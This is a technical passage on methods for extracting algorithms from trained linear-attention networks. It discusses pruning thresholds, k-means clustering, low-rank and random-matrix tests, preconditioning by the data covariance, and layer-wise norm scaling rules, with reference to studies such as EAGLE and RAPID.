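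The rule also fails at lower noise levels than the first example suggests. With noise of mean size 0.05a, τ rises to 0.139a and about ten noise entries remain after pruning. The largest noise entry is typically about 0.19a, so any threshold between 0.3a and 0.9a would have separated the two groups. A histogram of the absolute entries would show this gap, which makes it a better way to choose the threshold than a fixed multiple of the mean.

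### The same operations in network compression

Engineers developed pruning and weight-sharing to make networks smaller and faster. *Deep Compression*, which *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) cites among earlier work, combined pruning with trained quantisation. *Ternary Weight Networks* (2016) reduced the weights in each layer to three values (zero, a shared positive number and its negative) and chose the threshold for zeroing weights that kept the result closest to the originals. *Trained Ternary Quantization* (2016) set the threshold at 0.05 times the largest weight in each layer, or fixed the same share of zeros for every layer. Low error is enough for compression, whether or not the zeros form a pattern that anyone can describe, but it is only one of the conditions for extraction, which must produce a true description of the trained network.

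The difference in purpose affects the thresholds. For Gaussian weights, the threshold that minimises the squared distance is about 0.77 times the mean absolute weight, roughly half the EAGLE value. It keeps more than half of the entries, which preserves the weights well but would leave far too many to read. The rule based on the largest weight removes about 91% of the entries in the diagonal example but only about 12% in the Gaussian one, so here the share of zeros does give information about the matrix. But it also leaves about 18 noise entries in the diagonal example, as many as the entries worth keeping.

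### One threshold or many

A single threshold for all matrices makes no sense with linear attention, because a constant can move between W_QK and W_VP without changing the output. A common cutoff could therefore delete all of one matrix and keep all of the other. The EAGLE rule avoids this by scaling τ with the matrix.

The relative threshold would keep 23% of a layer's entries even if training had left only noise there, and those entries would look like a pattern that needs explaining. Deleting the layer's whole correction first and checking whether the predictions change guards against this mistake.

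Even within one matrix, a single threshold can be wrong if the blocks differ in scale. In the classification networks, the feature diagonal holds α, while the centred label block for three classes has 2γ/3 on its diagonal and −γ/3 elsewhere. If γ = 0.3α and there are seven features, τ is 0.123α, so the rule keeps the label diagonal (0.2α) but deletes the off-diagonal entries (magnitude 0.1α), which are part of the pattern. This weakens the block's effect on differences between classes by a third, and the error will probably rise. Increasing the diagonal to 0.3α would repair the predictions on fully labelled inputs but hide the fact that the description is wrong.

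### Fitting a template instead

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) used no threshold in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, a further account of the classification study. They chose a block pattern with two free constants and projected each trained matrix onto it by finding the constants that bring the pattern closest to the matrix. The projection keeps the small off-diagonal label entries because they are part of the pattern.

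The RAPID study used an even simpler template. Its networks have 15 features and one label column, so each weight product is 16 × 16. Lutz and colleagues replaced W_QK with a multiple of the identity on the features and zeros elsewhere, and W_VP with a multiple of the full identity. They set each constant to the mean of the feature diagonal and discarded every off-diagonal entry. This reduces the 512 entries in each layer to two constants.

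As with the permutations in the classification study, training imposed most of this regularity, because random rotations push each product towards one constant for the features and one for the label. The findings beyond this are that the label constant in W_QK is negligible and the two constants in W_VP are about equal.

Projection is a much stricter test than thresholding if one also reports how much of the matrix lies outside the template. A template with a single constant captures on average 1/400 of the squared norm of a random 20 × 20 Gaussian matrix, but almost 99% in the diagonal example. A random matrix that looks plausible after thresholding would therefore fail this test. However, one has to choose the template first, usually after looking at the matrices, and projection misses any pattern outside it, so thresholding is more useful for discovering a pattern, which projection can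 then confirm.

An algorithm can still be hard to read from the weights after they are reduced to a few constants. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained deep linear-attention networks to predict the next state of a linear system. They replaced the weights with averages along the diagonals of their blocks, which reduced each head from 3,200 numbers to 16 and barely changed the loss in a six-layer network. But they found the resulting expression convoluted and couldn't match it exactly to the method they had proposed, so they turned to indirect evidence from the network's internal states.

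They also ran a check that deserves wider use, gradually moving the weights from their trained values to the simplified ones. The error barely rose along the way. Networks between two unrelated solutions with the same error would usually perform worse, so this result suggests that the simplified weights are a tidier version of the same solution.

### Clustering, order and starting points

Lutz and colleagues put clustering before sparsification when they describe the EAGLE simplification in the main text, but put thresholding first in the appendix. The order matters if the clustering method is k-means, the usual choice. The algorithm starts from k guessed values, assigns every entry to the nearest one, moves each value to the mean of its entries, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The result depends on the starting guesses.

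If α₂ = −1 and α₃ = −1.9, which is close to the ratio in the EAGLE networks, W_VP has 18 entries near −1, two near −1.9 and 380 near zero. K-means with k = 3, started from three randomly chosen entries, almost always ends with the wrong values. One is −1.09, the average of all 20 large entries, and the other two are close to zero and split the noise between them. K-means can find the right values only if at least two of its starting points are large entries, which happens in about one random start in 150. A formula built from the wrong values would update all four blocks at the same rate, whereas the network changes C and D almost twice as fast as A and B.

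Pruning before clustering removes this problem. Only 20 numbers remain, and once they are sorted, there are 19 places to split them into two clusters, so one can try them all. If there is a reason to cluster first, spreading out the starting points and repeating the run many times makes the failure much less likely.

Step 6 uses the prediction error to choose the number of clusters, since adding clusters always brings the simplified matrix closer to the trained one. The positions of the values also matter. If the two −1.9 entries lie exactly in the columns of C and D, the third value has a role in the algorithm. An extra value that improves the error only slightly and has entries scattered over the matrix is probably fitting noise.

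### All layers at once or one at a time

Simplifying one layer while leaving the others intact shows where the simplification fails. In softmax transformers, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the inputs had enough dimensions, the replacement worked well in every layer except the first, which, unlike the others, combined successive inputs.

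An extracted algorithm has no trained matrices in any layer, so the final test must replace them all at once. Small errors can accumulate over depth, and every layer receives states slightly different from those in training. Two layers can also compensate for each other, so removing a term from both can be harmful even when removing it from either one alone is not.

In the RAPID study, Lutz and colleagues replaced all 30 layers at once and used the same random rotations in both networks. The squared correlation between the two networks' predictions was above 0.98, and the mean squared error changed by 0.0064. This change is small compared with the variance of the correct answers, which is 1. It is less impressive for a method meant to solve equations exactly, because an error of this size can hide much of what the last layers do.

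A sensible order is to simplify single layers first, to find the difficult ones, and then all of them together.

### Why retraining is risky

Compression methods often train the network further so that the remaining weights can compensate for the removed ones. In *Extreme Model Compression with Structured Sparsity at Low Precision* (2025), training continues for about 120 passes through the data with a penalty on the distance between each weight and its simplified value. This penalty should bring the weights close to a few values by the end. *Sparsity-Control Ternary Weight Networks* (2020) has a setting that controls the share of zeros in the trained network, so an engineer can choose the sparsity in advance.

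Retraining after pruning can create the structure that the extraction is meant to reveal. Suppose that pruning a matrix to its diagonal raises the error tenfold, and that retraining with the other entries fixed at zero brings it back down. This shows that a diagonal network can solve the task, but not that the original network solved it that way. One control is to retrain with the same number of non-zero entries in random positions. If that network recovers too, the diagonal network's recovery is not evidence that the diagonal matters.

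As Lutz and colleagues describe it, the EAGLE procedure goes straight from clustering to evaluation. Refitting only the two or three constants in each layer would be a milder intervention, since so few numbers can't compensate for much. But a 30-layer network with two constants per layer still has 60 constants, so one should report the error both before and after refitting.

Imposing sparsity is legitimate if the sparse network is itself the object of study. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with as few as one in 1,000 weights nonzero. One of them tracks how deeply brackets are nested using a circuit of only seven nodes and four connections. The researchers used their analysis of this circuit to construct distracting inputs that mislead the model, which is good evidence that they understood it. An ordinary dense model might track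 brackets in another way.

### Do the zeros appear without being imposed?

Theoretical work often assumes that certain blocks are zero, because the mathematics would otherwise be intractable. One can test this assumption by training all the weights and checking whether those blocks end up close to zero.

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, analysed a single linear attention layer that reads regression examples and improves an estimate of the regression weights. They applied the layer repeatedly, each time adding the latest estimate to the input. For D features, the layer has two (2D + 2) × (2D + 2) matrices. In their theory, only one D × D block is trainable, and all other entries are fixed at zero or simple constants. With D = 50, that leaves 2,500 of the 20,808 entries free.

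When they trained all the entries, the large weights appeared in the expected blocks and the others stayed close to zero. The pattern was clearer with 200 training tasks than with 20, though they had also increased the number of examples. This makes sense because the task looks the same after any rotation of the features, and several of the zeros follow from that symmetry. A small sample of tasks doesn't have this symmetry, and the network can learn the sample's accidental patterns. The EAGLE data have a similar symmetry in the columns of A and B, and those networks trained on millions of matrices, so sampling accidents should have little effect on their weights.

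This gives only moderate support for setting faint blocks to zero. A heat map doesn't show how much deleting those blocks would change the error. Some of them can't affect the output at all, and Takanami and Pehlevan penalized the size of the weights, which would shrink such blocks whatever the algorithm. The most informative block would let the estimate change without reference to the examples. The symmetry would allow this block to be a multiple of the identity, so its near-absence after full training reflects what the network learned.

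### Small weights in a high-precision solver

If the network is very accurate, a weight near zero may still be too large to prune. If a simplification changes η by 1% in the gradient descent step W ← W − η(WA − B)Aᵀ, the iteration becomes slightly faster or slower but still converges to the same answer, because WA − B is zero there. But if the simplification multiplies B by 1.001 and leaves WA unchanged, the iteration converges to an answer that is 0.1% too large, and extra steps won't correct this. Two weights that have to cancel at the solution therefore need to be much more precise than a step size does. Takanami and Pehlevan's layer contains such a pair, because its update leaves the true answer unchanged only if two of the constants are equal and opposite.

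For answers of about size 1, an error of 0.1% adds one millionth to the mean squared error. That increase would be negligible in the EAGLE networks, which have an error of 0.001, but not in the solvers that *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) trains to carry out steps of gradient descent. Applied repeatedly, those solvers reach a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹³, and adding one millionth would make it ten million times larger. A threshold of 1.5 times the mean could easily delete weights that such a solver depends on.

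Most networks never become this precise. Liu and colleagues found that standard training stalled at an error of around 10⁻⁵ even when the architecture could represent gradient descent almost exactly. They traced the problem to random variation between training batches and needed a special training procedure to overcome it. This variation may also explain part of the faint background in ordinary trained matrices.

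Repetition can also magnify small errors. When Takanami and Pehlevan trained on too few tasks, the learned update improved the estimate at first but made it worse after more applications, so checking a single application would have missed the problem. For an accurate solver, one should therefore run the simplified version for as many steps as the original, compare the difference between their results with the original's final error, and lower τ until the difference is well below that error.

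## Testing whether a weight matrix is diagonal, low-rank or random

Pruning works when a few entries of a matrix clearly stand out, which they don't in the computation-limited EAGLE networks. The part of W_QK that acts on the columns of A and B is an 18 × 18 block with entries of many sizes throughout, and no threshold splits them into two groups. The block may still have a simple structure that shows in its singular values and statistics, so Lutz and colleagues test whether the matrices are sparse, low-rank or random.

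To test a matrix for structure, we need a measure of that structure and the value the measure takes by chance. The table gives typical values for four kinds of 18 × 18 matrix, each as a share of the matrix's squared norm. The values come from standard formulas, not from the EAGLE study.

| Matrix | On the diagonal | Captured by one multiple of the identity | Captured by the five largest singular values |
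|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the identity | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Independent Gaussian entries | 6% | 0.3% | 67% |
| Projection onto 5 random dimensions | 35% | 28% | 100% |
| Average of ten such projections | 81% | 79% | about 60% |

### Diagonal matrices

Two numbers describe how diagonal a matrix is. One is the share s of the squared norm that lies on the diagonal, which is about 1/n for an n × n matrix of independent random entries. The other is the spread v of the diagonal entries, their standard deviation divided by their mean.

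Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, used a measure that combines the two:

Dist(M, I) = min over α of ‖M − αI‖_F / ‖M‖_F.

The Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the best α is the mean of the diagonal. Dist is 0 for a multiple of the identity and close to 1 for a large random matrix. Algebra gives 1 − Dist² = s/(1 + v²), so a matrix with 99% of its squared norm on the diagonal (s = 0.99) but a spread of 0.5 (v = 0.5) has a Dist of 0.46, far from 0.

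The spread of the diagonal entries determines whether a single constant can replace the block. If the entries are equal, it can, and the resulting formula works for matrices of any size. If they differ, the block assigns a separate step size to each coordinate, so the extracted rule still contains 18 trained numbers and gives no way to choose a nineteenth. For W_VP, which has two constants, one should compute the spread within each block.

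Heat maps make matrices look more diagonal than they are, because off-diagonal entries can be individually small but numerous enough to dominate. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, found visible diagonals in pretrained image-recognition transformers, mostly positive in the query–key product and negative in the value–projection product. They suggested that W_Q and W_K may be roughly the same random matrix Z, which would be 192 × 64 in their smallest model. If Z has Gaussian entries of variance 1/64, the diagonal entries of ZZᵀ are close to 1 and the others are typically about 1/8 in size. The diagonal is easy to see but accounts for only about 26% of the squared norm. ZZᵀ also has rank 64, so its null space has 128 of the 192 dimensions.

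The threshold rule from the pruning step makes a low-rank projection look even more diagonal. Applied to a random 18 × 18 projection of rank 5, it deletes about four fifths of the off-diagonal entries and keeps about 15 of the 18 diagonal ones. The result looks roughly diagonal and generally no longer has rank 5, so the rank test should come before any thresholding.

It should also come before any averaging, which hides the sketches: over just ten runs, it raises the diagonal share from 35% to 81%.

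### Low-rank matrices

To find a matrix's numerical rank, one sorts its singular values and looks for a sudden drop. One then sets the values after the drop to zero, puts the truncated matrix back into the network and measures how much the predictions change.

The share of the norm that the truncated matrix keeps is, by itself, poor evidence of low rank. Random singular values are far from equal, so even in a Gaussian matrix the five largest of 18 hold about 67% of the squared norm. A sharp drop between neighbouring singular values is more convincing. Near the fifth singular value of a Gaussian matrix, neighbouring values typically differ by only about 10%, so a tenfold drop from the fifth to the sixth would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

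A clear drop in the singular values does not establish why a matrix has low rank. In the computation-limited regime, the architecture caps the rank of W_QK at 5. Ordinary language models have a similar cap because each head's query and key matrices are much narrower than the state.

Low rank can also come from the training settings. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much as a penalty on squared weights would. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that such a penalty on two factors has the same local minima as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product. To produce a singular value s, the factors must contribute sizes a and b with ab = s. The penalty (a² + b²)/2 is smallest when a and b both equal √s, where it equals s.

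This kind of penalty sets small singular values to zero. In the simple linear network that Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed, a penalty of strength λ reduces each singular value s of the target to s − λ, or to zero if λ is larger than s. With λ = 0.5, the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the product has rank 3 although the target has rank 5. If the network had a single matrix instead of two factors, the same penalty would divide all five values by 1.5 and leave the rank at 5.

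The size of this effect varies a lot. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained billion-parameter language models and found that the usual weight decay of 0.1 left both products, W_QK and W_VP, close to their maximum possible rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of W_QK but barely changed that of W_VP. Retraining the network without weight decay is the obvious control. Lutz and colleagues list no weight decay among their settings, so it probably did not affect the EAGLE weights.

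If a matrix tests as low-rank, one can write it with fewer numbers, as a product of two narrow matrices. To learn what the matrix does, one also has to know which directions survive, how strongly it scales each, and whether other matrices in the network use the same directions.

### Random matrices and their null models

"Random" has no meaning in a test until one states the distribution. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual choices. For symmetric matrices with independent entries, the eigenvalues follow a semicircle. For a general matrix with independent entries, the Marchenko–Pastur law applies. If the matrix has m rows and n columns and its entries have standard deviation σ, nearly all the singular values lie between

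σ|√n − √m| and σ(√n + √m).

If the entries of an 18 × 18 matrix are independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its singular values should lie between 0 and about 8.5σ. A few singular values clearly above that upper edge suggest a few strong directions plus noise, which statisticians call a spiked model.

A projection onto r random dimensions needs a different null model. It has r eigenvalues of exactly 1, and the rest are 0. These eigenvalues only show that the matrix is a projection. A projection onto r of the coordinate axes has the same eigenvalues, but its entries are all 0 or 1, so a test for randomness has to use the entries. For a random projection with r = 5 in 18 dimensions, the diagonal entries have a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and the off-diagonal entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

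The wrong null model can make a random matrix look structured. W_QK is the product of W_Q and W_K, and a product of two Gaussian matrices doesn't follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For large square matrices, the product's largest singular value is about 2.6 times the root mean square of all its singular values, compared with 2 times for a single Gaussian matrix. About 6% of the product's singular values therefore lie above the Marchenko–Pastur edge before any training. Testing W_Q and W_K separately avoids this problem, but their spectra are partly arbitrary because an invertible matrix G can change them without changing the output.

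Underestimating the noise variance has a similar effect. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, compared the attention weights of 11 pretrained models with the Marchenko–Pastur law. They estimated the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square Gaussian matrix, this gives about a third of the true variance. With the standard Marchenko–Pastur edge as the cutoff, this estimate would flag about 31% of the singular values of pure noise as outliers. In the query matrices of the language model LLaMA-2-7B, they flagged 1,519 of 4,096, or 37%, so the count alone is weak evidence of learned structure.

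Simulation avoids both mistakes. It involves drawing matrices from the network's initial distribution, multiplying them as the layer does, and running the complete test, including the noise estimate, on the results. Shuffling the entries of the trained matrix provides a second control, because it keeps their distribution but randomizes their positions.

Any null model is hard to reject when the matrix is small. *Mind the Gap* (2024) explains that the laws above describe the limit of large matrices. An 18 × 18 block has only 18 eigenvalues. For 18 independent values, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample with a distribution, rejects at the 5% level only if the two cumulative distributions differ by more than 0.31 somewhere. Eigenvalues aren't independent, so that cutoff needs to be checked by simulation. The entries also provide less evidence than their number suggests. A symmetric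 18 × 18 matrix has 171 distinct entries, but 65 numbers are enough to specify a projection of rank 5. A projection onto five smooth cosine waves has entries of similar sizes in a completely regular pattern, which a histogram can't show because it ignores position.

A network can depend on a matrix that looks random. Some matrices look random because training barely changed them. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that the attention-output matrices of three language models stayed close to the Marchenko–Pastur law, while the query matrices departed from it. They also trained two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. When they removed singular values making up 80% of the sum in those two layers, the fully trained network's accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 50%. The partly frozen network's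 accuracy fell from 46% to chance, because its later layers had adapted to those particular random values.

Dewage and colleagues saw something similar in LLaMA-3-8B. They deleted 7,013 singular values that their test had classed as noise, about a fifth of all those in the value matrices. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, dropped from 66% to 25%, the level expected from guessing.

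Before concluding that an algorithm uses a random matrix, one should replace the trained matrix with a new draw from the distribution it appears to follow. If the network performs as well as before, only the distribution matters, and the extracted rule can draw a matrix from it. If performance drops sharply, the network depends on the specific entries of the trained matrix, even if they look random.

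### The sketch in the computation-limited networks

Lutz and colleagues found that both weight products in the computation-limited regime were block-diagonal, with nothing connecting the columns of A and B to those of C and D. The 2 × 2 block of W_VP for C and D was a multiple of the identity, as in the unconstrained network.

The leading 18 × 18 block of each product had a numerical rank of 5. Its eigenvalues formed clusters. The eigenvalues and the distribution of the block's entries matched those of SSᵀ, where S is a random 18 × 5 matrix with orthonormal columns. When rescaled to a spectral norm of 1, the leading blocks of W_QK and W_VP agreed up to sign, with a relative difference of 0.28.

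These findings differ greatly in how much they prove. The W_QK block has the highest rank the architecture allows, so its rank is not a discovery. W_VP was slightly less constrained. The architecture allows it seven dimensions, so its leading block could have had rank 7 if the network had left columns C and D unchanged, but updating those columns uses two of the seven.

Leftover initialisation could explain a random-looking histogram, but not five equal eigenvalues. If W_Q and W_K were the same 18 × 5 Gaussian matrix, their product would also have five positive eigenvalues, but the largest would typically be about six times the smallest. If the factors were independent, as they are at the start of training, the product would read from one set of five directions and write to another. Even with five equal singular values, its non-zero eigenvalues would mostly have an absolute value of about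 0.5 or less. Eigenvalues near 1 therefore mean that the block reads and writes the same five directions and scales them equally.

The agreement between the two products is at least as important. A short calculation gives the chance level, which the EAGLE study doesn't state. For two independent projections P and Q onto r of n dimensions, the expected squared distance is

‖P − Q‖_F² = 2r − 2r²/n.

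With r = 5 and n = 18, the expected squared distance between independent projections is 7.22, so the distance is about 2.69. Dividing by ‖P‖_F = √5 gives a relative difference of about 1.2, more than four times the reported 0.28. If 0.28 is also a Frobenius distance and both blocks are exact projections, the two five-dimensional spaces differ by a typical angle of about 11 degrees, compared with 58 degrees for independent ones. This is strong evidence for a shared sketch, but not for identical sketches, and a rule with a single S omits the difference between them.

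The random orientation of S is weaker evidence about the algorithm. The training data look the same after any rotation of the columns of A and B, so no five directions are better than any others. If a network can use only five, the initialisation and training noise determine which ones. Any algorithm would be expected to produce a random-looking subspace under these conditions. The symmetry also makes equal eigenvalues and a shared subspace natural, but doesn't require them.

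The trained sketch also differs from the one in the extracted algorithm. The network's S is fixed after training, so each layer uses the same five directions for every input, whereas the algorithm that Lutz and colleagues analyse draws a new, independent S at every step. A single layer's behaviour on the training data can't reveal this difference, because a fixed sketch applied to randomly oriented matrices gives the same statistics as a random sketch. Other data can reveal it, because if the rows of A and B are orthogonal to a layer's five directions, the layer does nothing every time that input appears. Drawing new sketches prevents this from being permanent, but the algorithm must keep drawing them for as long as it iterates, which affects the solver's speed.

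Several layers together can differ from independent draws even on the training data. Four layers with five directions each can cover all 18 dimensions only if their subspaces overlap little, and training might have arranged them that way. Two independent five-dimensional subspaces share on average 5/18 (28%) of their squared norm, so a clearly lower overlap between layers would be a sign of coordination.

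The redraw test can determine whether this matters. It gives each layer its own new, independent sketch, uses that sketch in both W_QK and W_VP, and keeps the trained constants. Rotating the sketches of all layers together would not test this, because the symmetry of the data guarantees the same average error. If independent sketches raise the error, the trained layers divide the work between them in a way that the extracted rule does not capture.

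### When the training data enter the weights

A matrix can fail all three tests and still have a short formula. The best-understood example is the fixed matrix that preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by before each step. A well-chosen matrix speeds up convergence by compensating for directions in which the data vary little.

Ahn and colleagues studied linear attention on regression problems whose inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each input feature varies and how the features vary together. Each problem has new examples and new regression weights, but Σ stays the same throughout training, so the network can store it.

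For a single layer, they proved what the best weights are. Write Σ = UΛUᵀ, where U is a rotation and Λ is diagonal with entries λ₁, …, λ_d. With n examples per problem, the part of W_QK that acts on the features is, up to sign and scale, a matrix with the same axes U and the eigenvalues

1 / ((1 + 1/n)λᵢ + (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/n).

For large n, this is nearly Σ⁻¹. For small n, the sum in the denominator pulls the eigenvalues together and makes the method more conservative. For example, with λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1, the ratio of the two eigenvalues is 3.4 when n = 20 and 2.6 when n = 5, compared with 4 for Σ⁻¹. The weights therefore depend on the number of examples as well as on the data, and comparing them only with Σ⁻¹ would show a mismatch.

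For deeper networks, they drew the regression weights with covariance Σ⁻¹ and proved a weaker result. Some network weights in which every layer's block is a multiple of Σ⁻¹ bring the gradient of the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches those weights, so they also trained three-layer networks with five features and 20 examples. Σ had eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/16, with its axes rotated at random for each of five runs.

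The diagonal test is hard to interpret for such a matrix. Even a perfect copy of Σ⁻¹ has a Dist of 0.78 from the identity, and on average 56% of its squared norm lies on the diagonal, against a chance level of 20%. Someone might mistake it for a noisy diagonal matrix and prune the off-diagonal entries. The result would be ordinary gradient descent with a different step size for each coordinate, which isn't what the network does.

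Ahn and colleagues instead multiplied each trained block on both sides by Σ^½, the matrix whose square is Σ, which turns Σ⁻¹ into the identity. During training, the Dist of the transformed blocks fell towards zero, while that of the untransformed blocks stayed constant. In a second experiment, they also let the network change the inputs from layer to layer. The blocks that changed the inputs became multiples of the identity without any transformation, while the query–key blocks again approached Σ⁻¹. When Σ = I, this method is GD++, so its update matches EAGLE's for a single missing number.

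The comparison explains why the EAGLE weights are so simple. Each EAGLE training matrix is badly conditioned, but the weak directions differ from one matrix to the next. Averaged over all matrices, the covariance of the rows is a multiple of the identity, so there is no preferred direction for the weights to store. If Σ had been fixed, the same architecture would probably have learned a matrix that clustering could not reduce to three constants.

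A block that the other tests do not explain is therefore worth comparing with the data covariance Σ. If the two have the same eigenvectors, one can plot their eigenvalues against each other and look for a formula relating them. Staats and colleagues similarly compared the singular vectors of a weight matrix in language models with the main directions of the states entering it. They found high overlap mostly where the singular values departed from the Marchenko–Pastur law. Retraining with a different Σ is a stricter test, because the block should change as the formula predicts.

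The extracted rule is then less general than EAGLE because it contains Σ, or an estimate of it. On data with a different covariance, it may be slower than plain gradient descent.

### Accuracy after truncation

If a model is just as accurate after a matrix is replaced with a low-rank version, that is weak evidence that the rest of the matrix was noise. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) removed the smaller singular values from a single layer of the language model GPT-J. Its accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 13.3% to 24.1%. But its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, got slightly worse, going from 4.8 to 5.0 for one type of matrix. GPT-J was trained to predict text, so the truncated model was plainly computing something different even though it answered more questions correctly.

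*Enhancing In-Context Learning Performance with just SVD-Based Weight Pruning* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect for tasks that a model learns from examples in its input. The best result sometimes came from removing 99.5% of a matrix's rank, but similar cuts in the first layers reduced accuracy to chance. If removing most of a matrix can raise accuracy, an unchanged score may be the result of a gain and a loss that cancel out.

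Truncation removes the smallest singular values because this changes the matrix least, but it can still harm the model's predictions more than other cuts. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined the matrix that turns a language model's final state into a score for each possible next word. Cutting its smallest singular values moved the scores less than a random cut of the same size but raised the prediction loss more. The directions removed carried much of the difference in score between the leading candidates, and a small change in that difference can reverse the model's choice. In line with this, *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) describes a compression method that learns which singular values to keep. At its strongest compression of LLaMA-2-7B, the method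 did better on every dataset than keeping the largest singular values.

The importance of small singular values can change during training. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest tenth of a language model's singular values before training it on a new task hardly reduced its final accuracy, but removing them after that training reduced it sharply. A truncation's harmlessness in one network is therefore weak evidence that it will be harmless in another with a different training history.

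Truncation is easier to check in numerical networks, because one can compare the truncated network's outputs number by number with those of the original. Before running the truncated network, one can also weight the truncation error by the data. If E is the part of the matrix that truncation removes, and K is the average of zᵀz over the rows z that enter the layer, then the average squared length of zE is the trace of EᵀKE. A small singular value in a direction where the states are large can contribute more to this error than a larger one in a direction where they are close to zero. In the EAGLE networks the states change with depth, so one has to compute K separately for each layer.

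## Tracing how the weights scale from layer to layer

After clustering, each layer of an unconstrained EAGLE network keeps three trained constants, which affect the output only through the products α₁α₂ and α₁α₃. A four-layer network therefore has eight numbers to explain. A formula containing these eight numbers would stop after four steps and suit only matrices like those in the training data. A general algorithm needs a rule that also gives the constants for a fifth layer or for data on a different scale.

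### Finding candidates

The first step is to plot each product against depth, and then against quantities measured on the state entering the layer, such as the norm of its A block. The goal is to find a combination of a product and a measured quantity that is constant across layers.

Checking how each term scales with the data narrows the search for a rule. A layer changes A by α₁α₂AAᵀA. Multiplying the data by 10 multiplies A by 10 but AAᵀA by 1,000, so the layer has the same relative effect only if α₁α₂ is 100 times smaller. Any rule that works at every scale must therefore set α₁α₂ to a constant divided by the square of some measure of the size of A. The same holds for α₁α₃. The condition number doesn't change with scale, so it can only appear as an extra factor.

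Size can still be measured in several ways. In the EAGLE data, a few directions dominate A, so its squared Frobenius norm starts at about twice its squared spectral norm. If the layers made all ten non-zero singular values equal, this ratio would rise to ten. A combination that stays constant across layers when computed with one norm can therefore change by up to a factor of five when computed with the other, so both are worth plotting.

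### The norm rule

Lutz and colleagues found that the spectral norm gives a nearly constant combination. Ignoring signs,

α₁α₂ ≈ η/‖A‖² and α₁α₃ ≈ γ/‖A‖², with η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9.

Here ‖A‖ is the largest norm that occurs at that layer in a training batch.

The paper's appendix gives a more precise ratio of 1.92 between the two products but misprints the formula as α₁α₃ ≈ 1.92·α₁α₃. The right side should be 1.92·α₁α₂, which agrees with the values 1 and 1.9 in the main text. The squared prediction error mentioned earlier (3.5 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of the network's own) appears alongside this ratio, so it is unclear how much of it comes from the norm rule.

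In the distributed regime, the same pair of constants appeared on all three machines. But Lutz and colleagues made the machines share one set of query, key and value transformations, which explains at least part of the agreement.

It is plausible that training would produce steps that depend on the batch maximum, because the matrix with the largest norm limits how large the steps can be. A layer multiplies the error in a direction with singular value σ by 1 − γσ²/‖A‖². For the matrix with the largest norm, this factor is −0.9 in its strongest direction, and the error there would grow if γ were above 2. The trained steps therefore seem to be almost as large as the largest matrices allow.

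The value η ≈ 1 therefore depends on how the norm is measured. A larger batch would usually contain a larger maximum and give a larger η. The constants also don't work with each matrix's own norm. In the one-number example with A = 2, B = 6 and C = 5, the correct answer is 15. With η = 1, γ = 1.9 and ‖A‖ = 2, the first step gives an estimate of 1.9 × 15 = 28.5 and reduces A and B to zero, so no later step can correct it. A version that measures each input's norm needs different constants, and the convergence proof uses η = 1/3 and γ = 1.

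### Depth or norm?

The constants in the first two layers affect A, so they also affect its norm in the third layer. A plot of the constants against that norm therefore partly compares the constants with themselves.

The norm rule turns each singular value σ of A into σ(1 − ησ²/M²), where M is the largest norm in the batch. With η = 1/3, the largest singular value shrinks from M to 2M/3, so its square falls to 4/9 of its previous value. The same happens in the next layer, so dividing by the squared norm is the same as multiplying the constant by 9/4 in every layer.

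With η = 1, a singular value equal to M becomes zero. The largest result, 0.385M, comes from a singular value of 0.577M, and a batch with thousands of singular values will almost certainly have some close to that. The square of the largest singular value therefore falls by a factor of 6.75 per layer. If the rule held exactly, the constants in the first four layers would be in the ratio 1 : 6.75 : 46 : 308, and nobody could tell from these numbers whether the constants follow the norm or grow geometrically with depth.

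Lutz and colleagues point out that this equivalence lets an algorithm with η = 1/3 measure ‖A‖ only once, at the start, because every later value follows from the factor 4/9.

The norm rule is still the better description because it is simpler. It has one free constant, while geometric growth needs a growth factor and a starting value that changes with the units of the data. But this simplicity does little to explain why training produced these values.

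An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by fixing the first layer's α₁α₂ at a tenth of its usual value and training everything else. The first layer would then reduce the largest norm only to 0.9M. The second layer's α₁α₂ should come out near 1.2/M² if training adjusts the constants to the norm, and stay near 6.75/M² if they depend on depth.

The existing evidence rests on very few points. The layer-by-layer comparison in the EAGLE study covers four updates. In the last layer, α₁α₂ affects only A and B, which no later layer uses, so training does not constrain its value. So four layers provide three informative values of α₁α₂ and four of α₁α₃. Averaging over ten runs makes each value more precise but does not add data at other depths. Fitting a straight line to three points on a logarithmic plot leaves only one degree of freedom for checking whether a line is appropriate.

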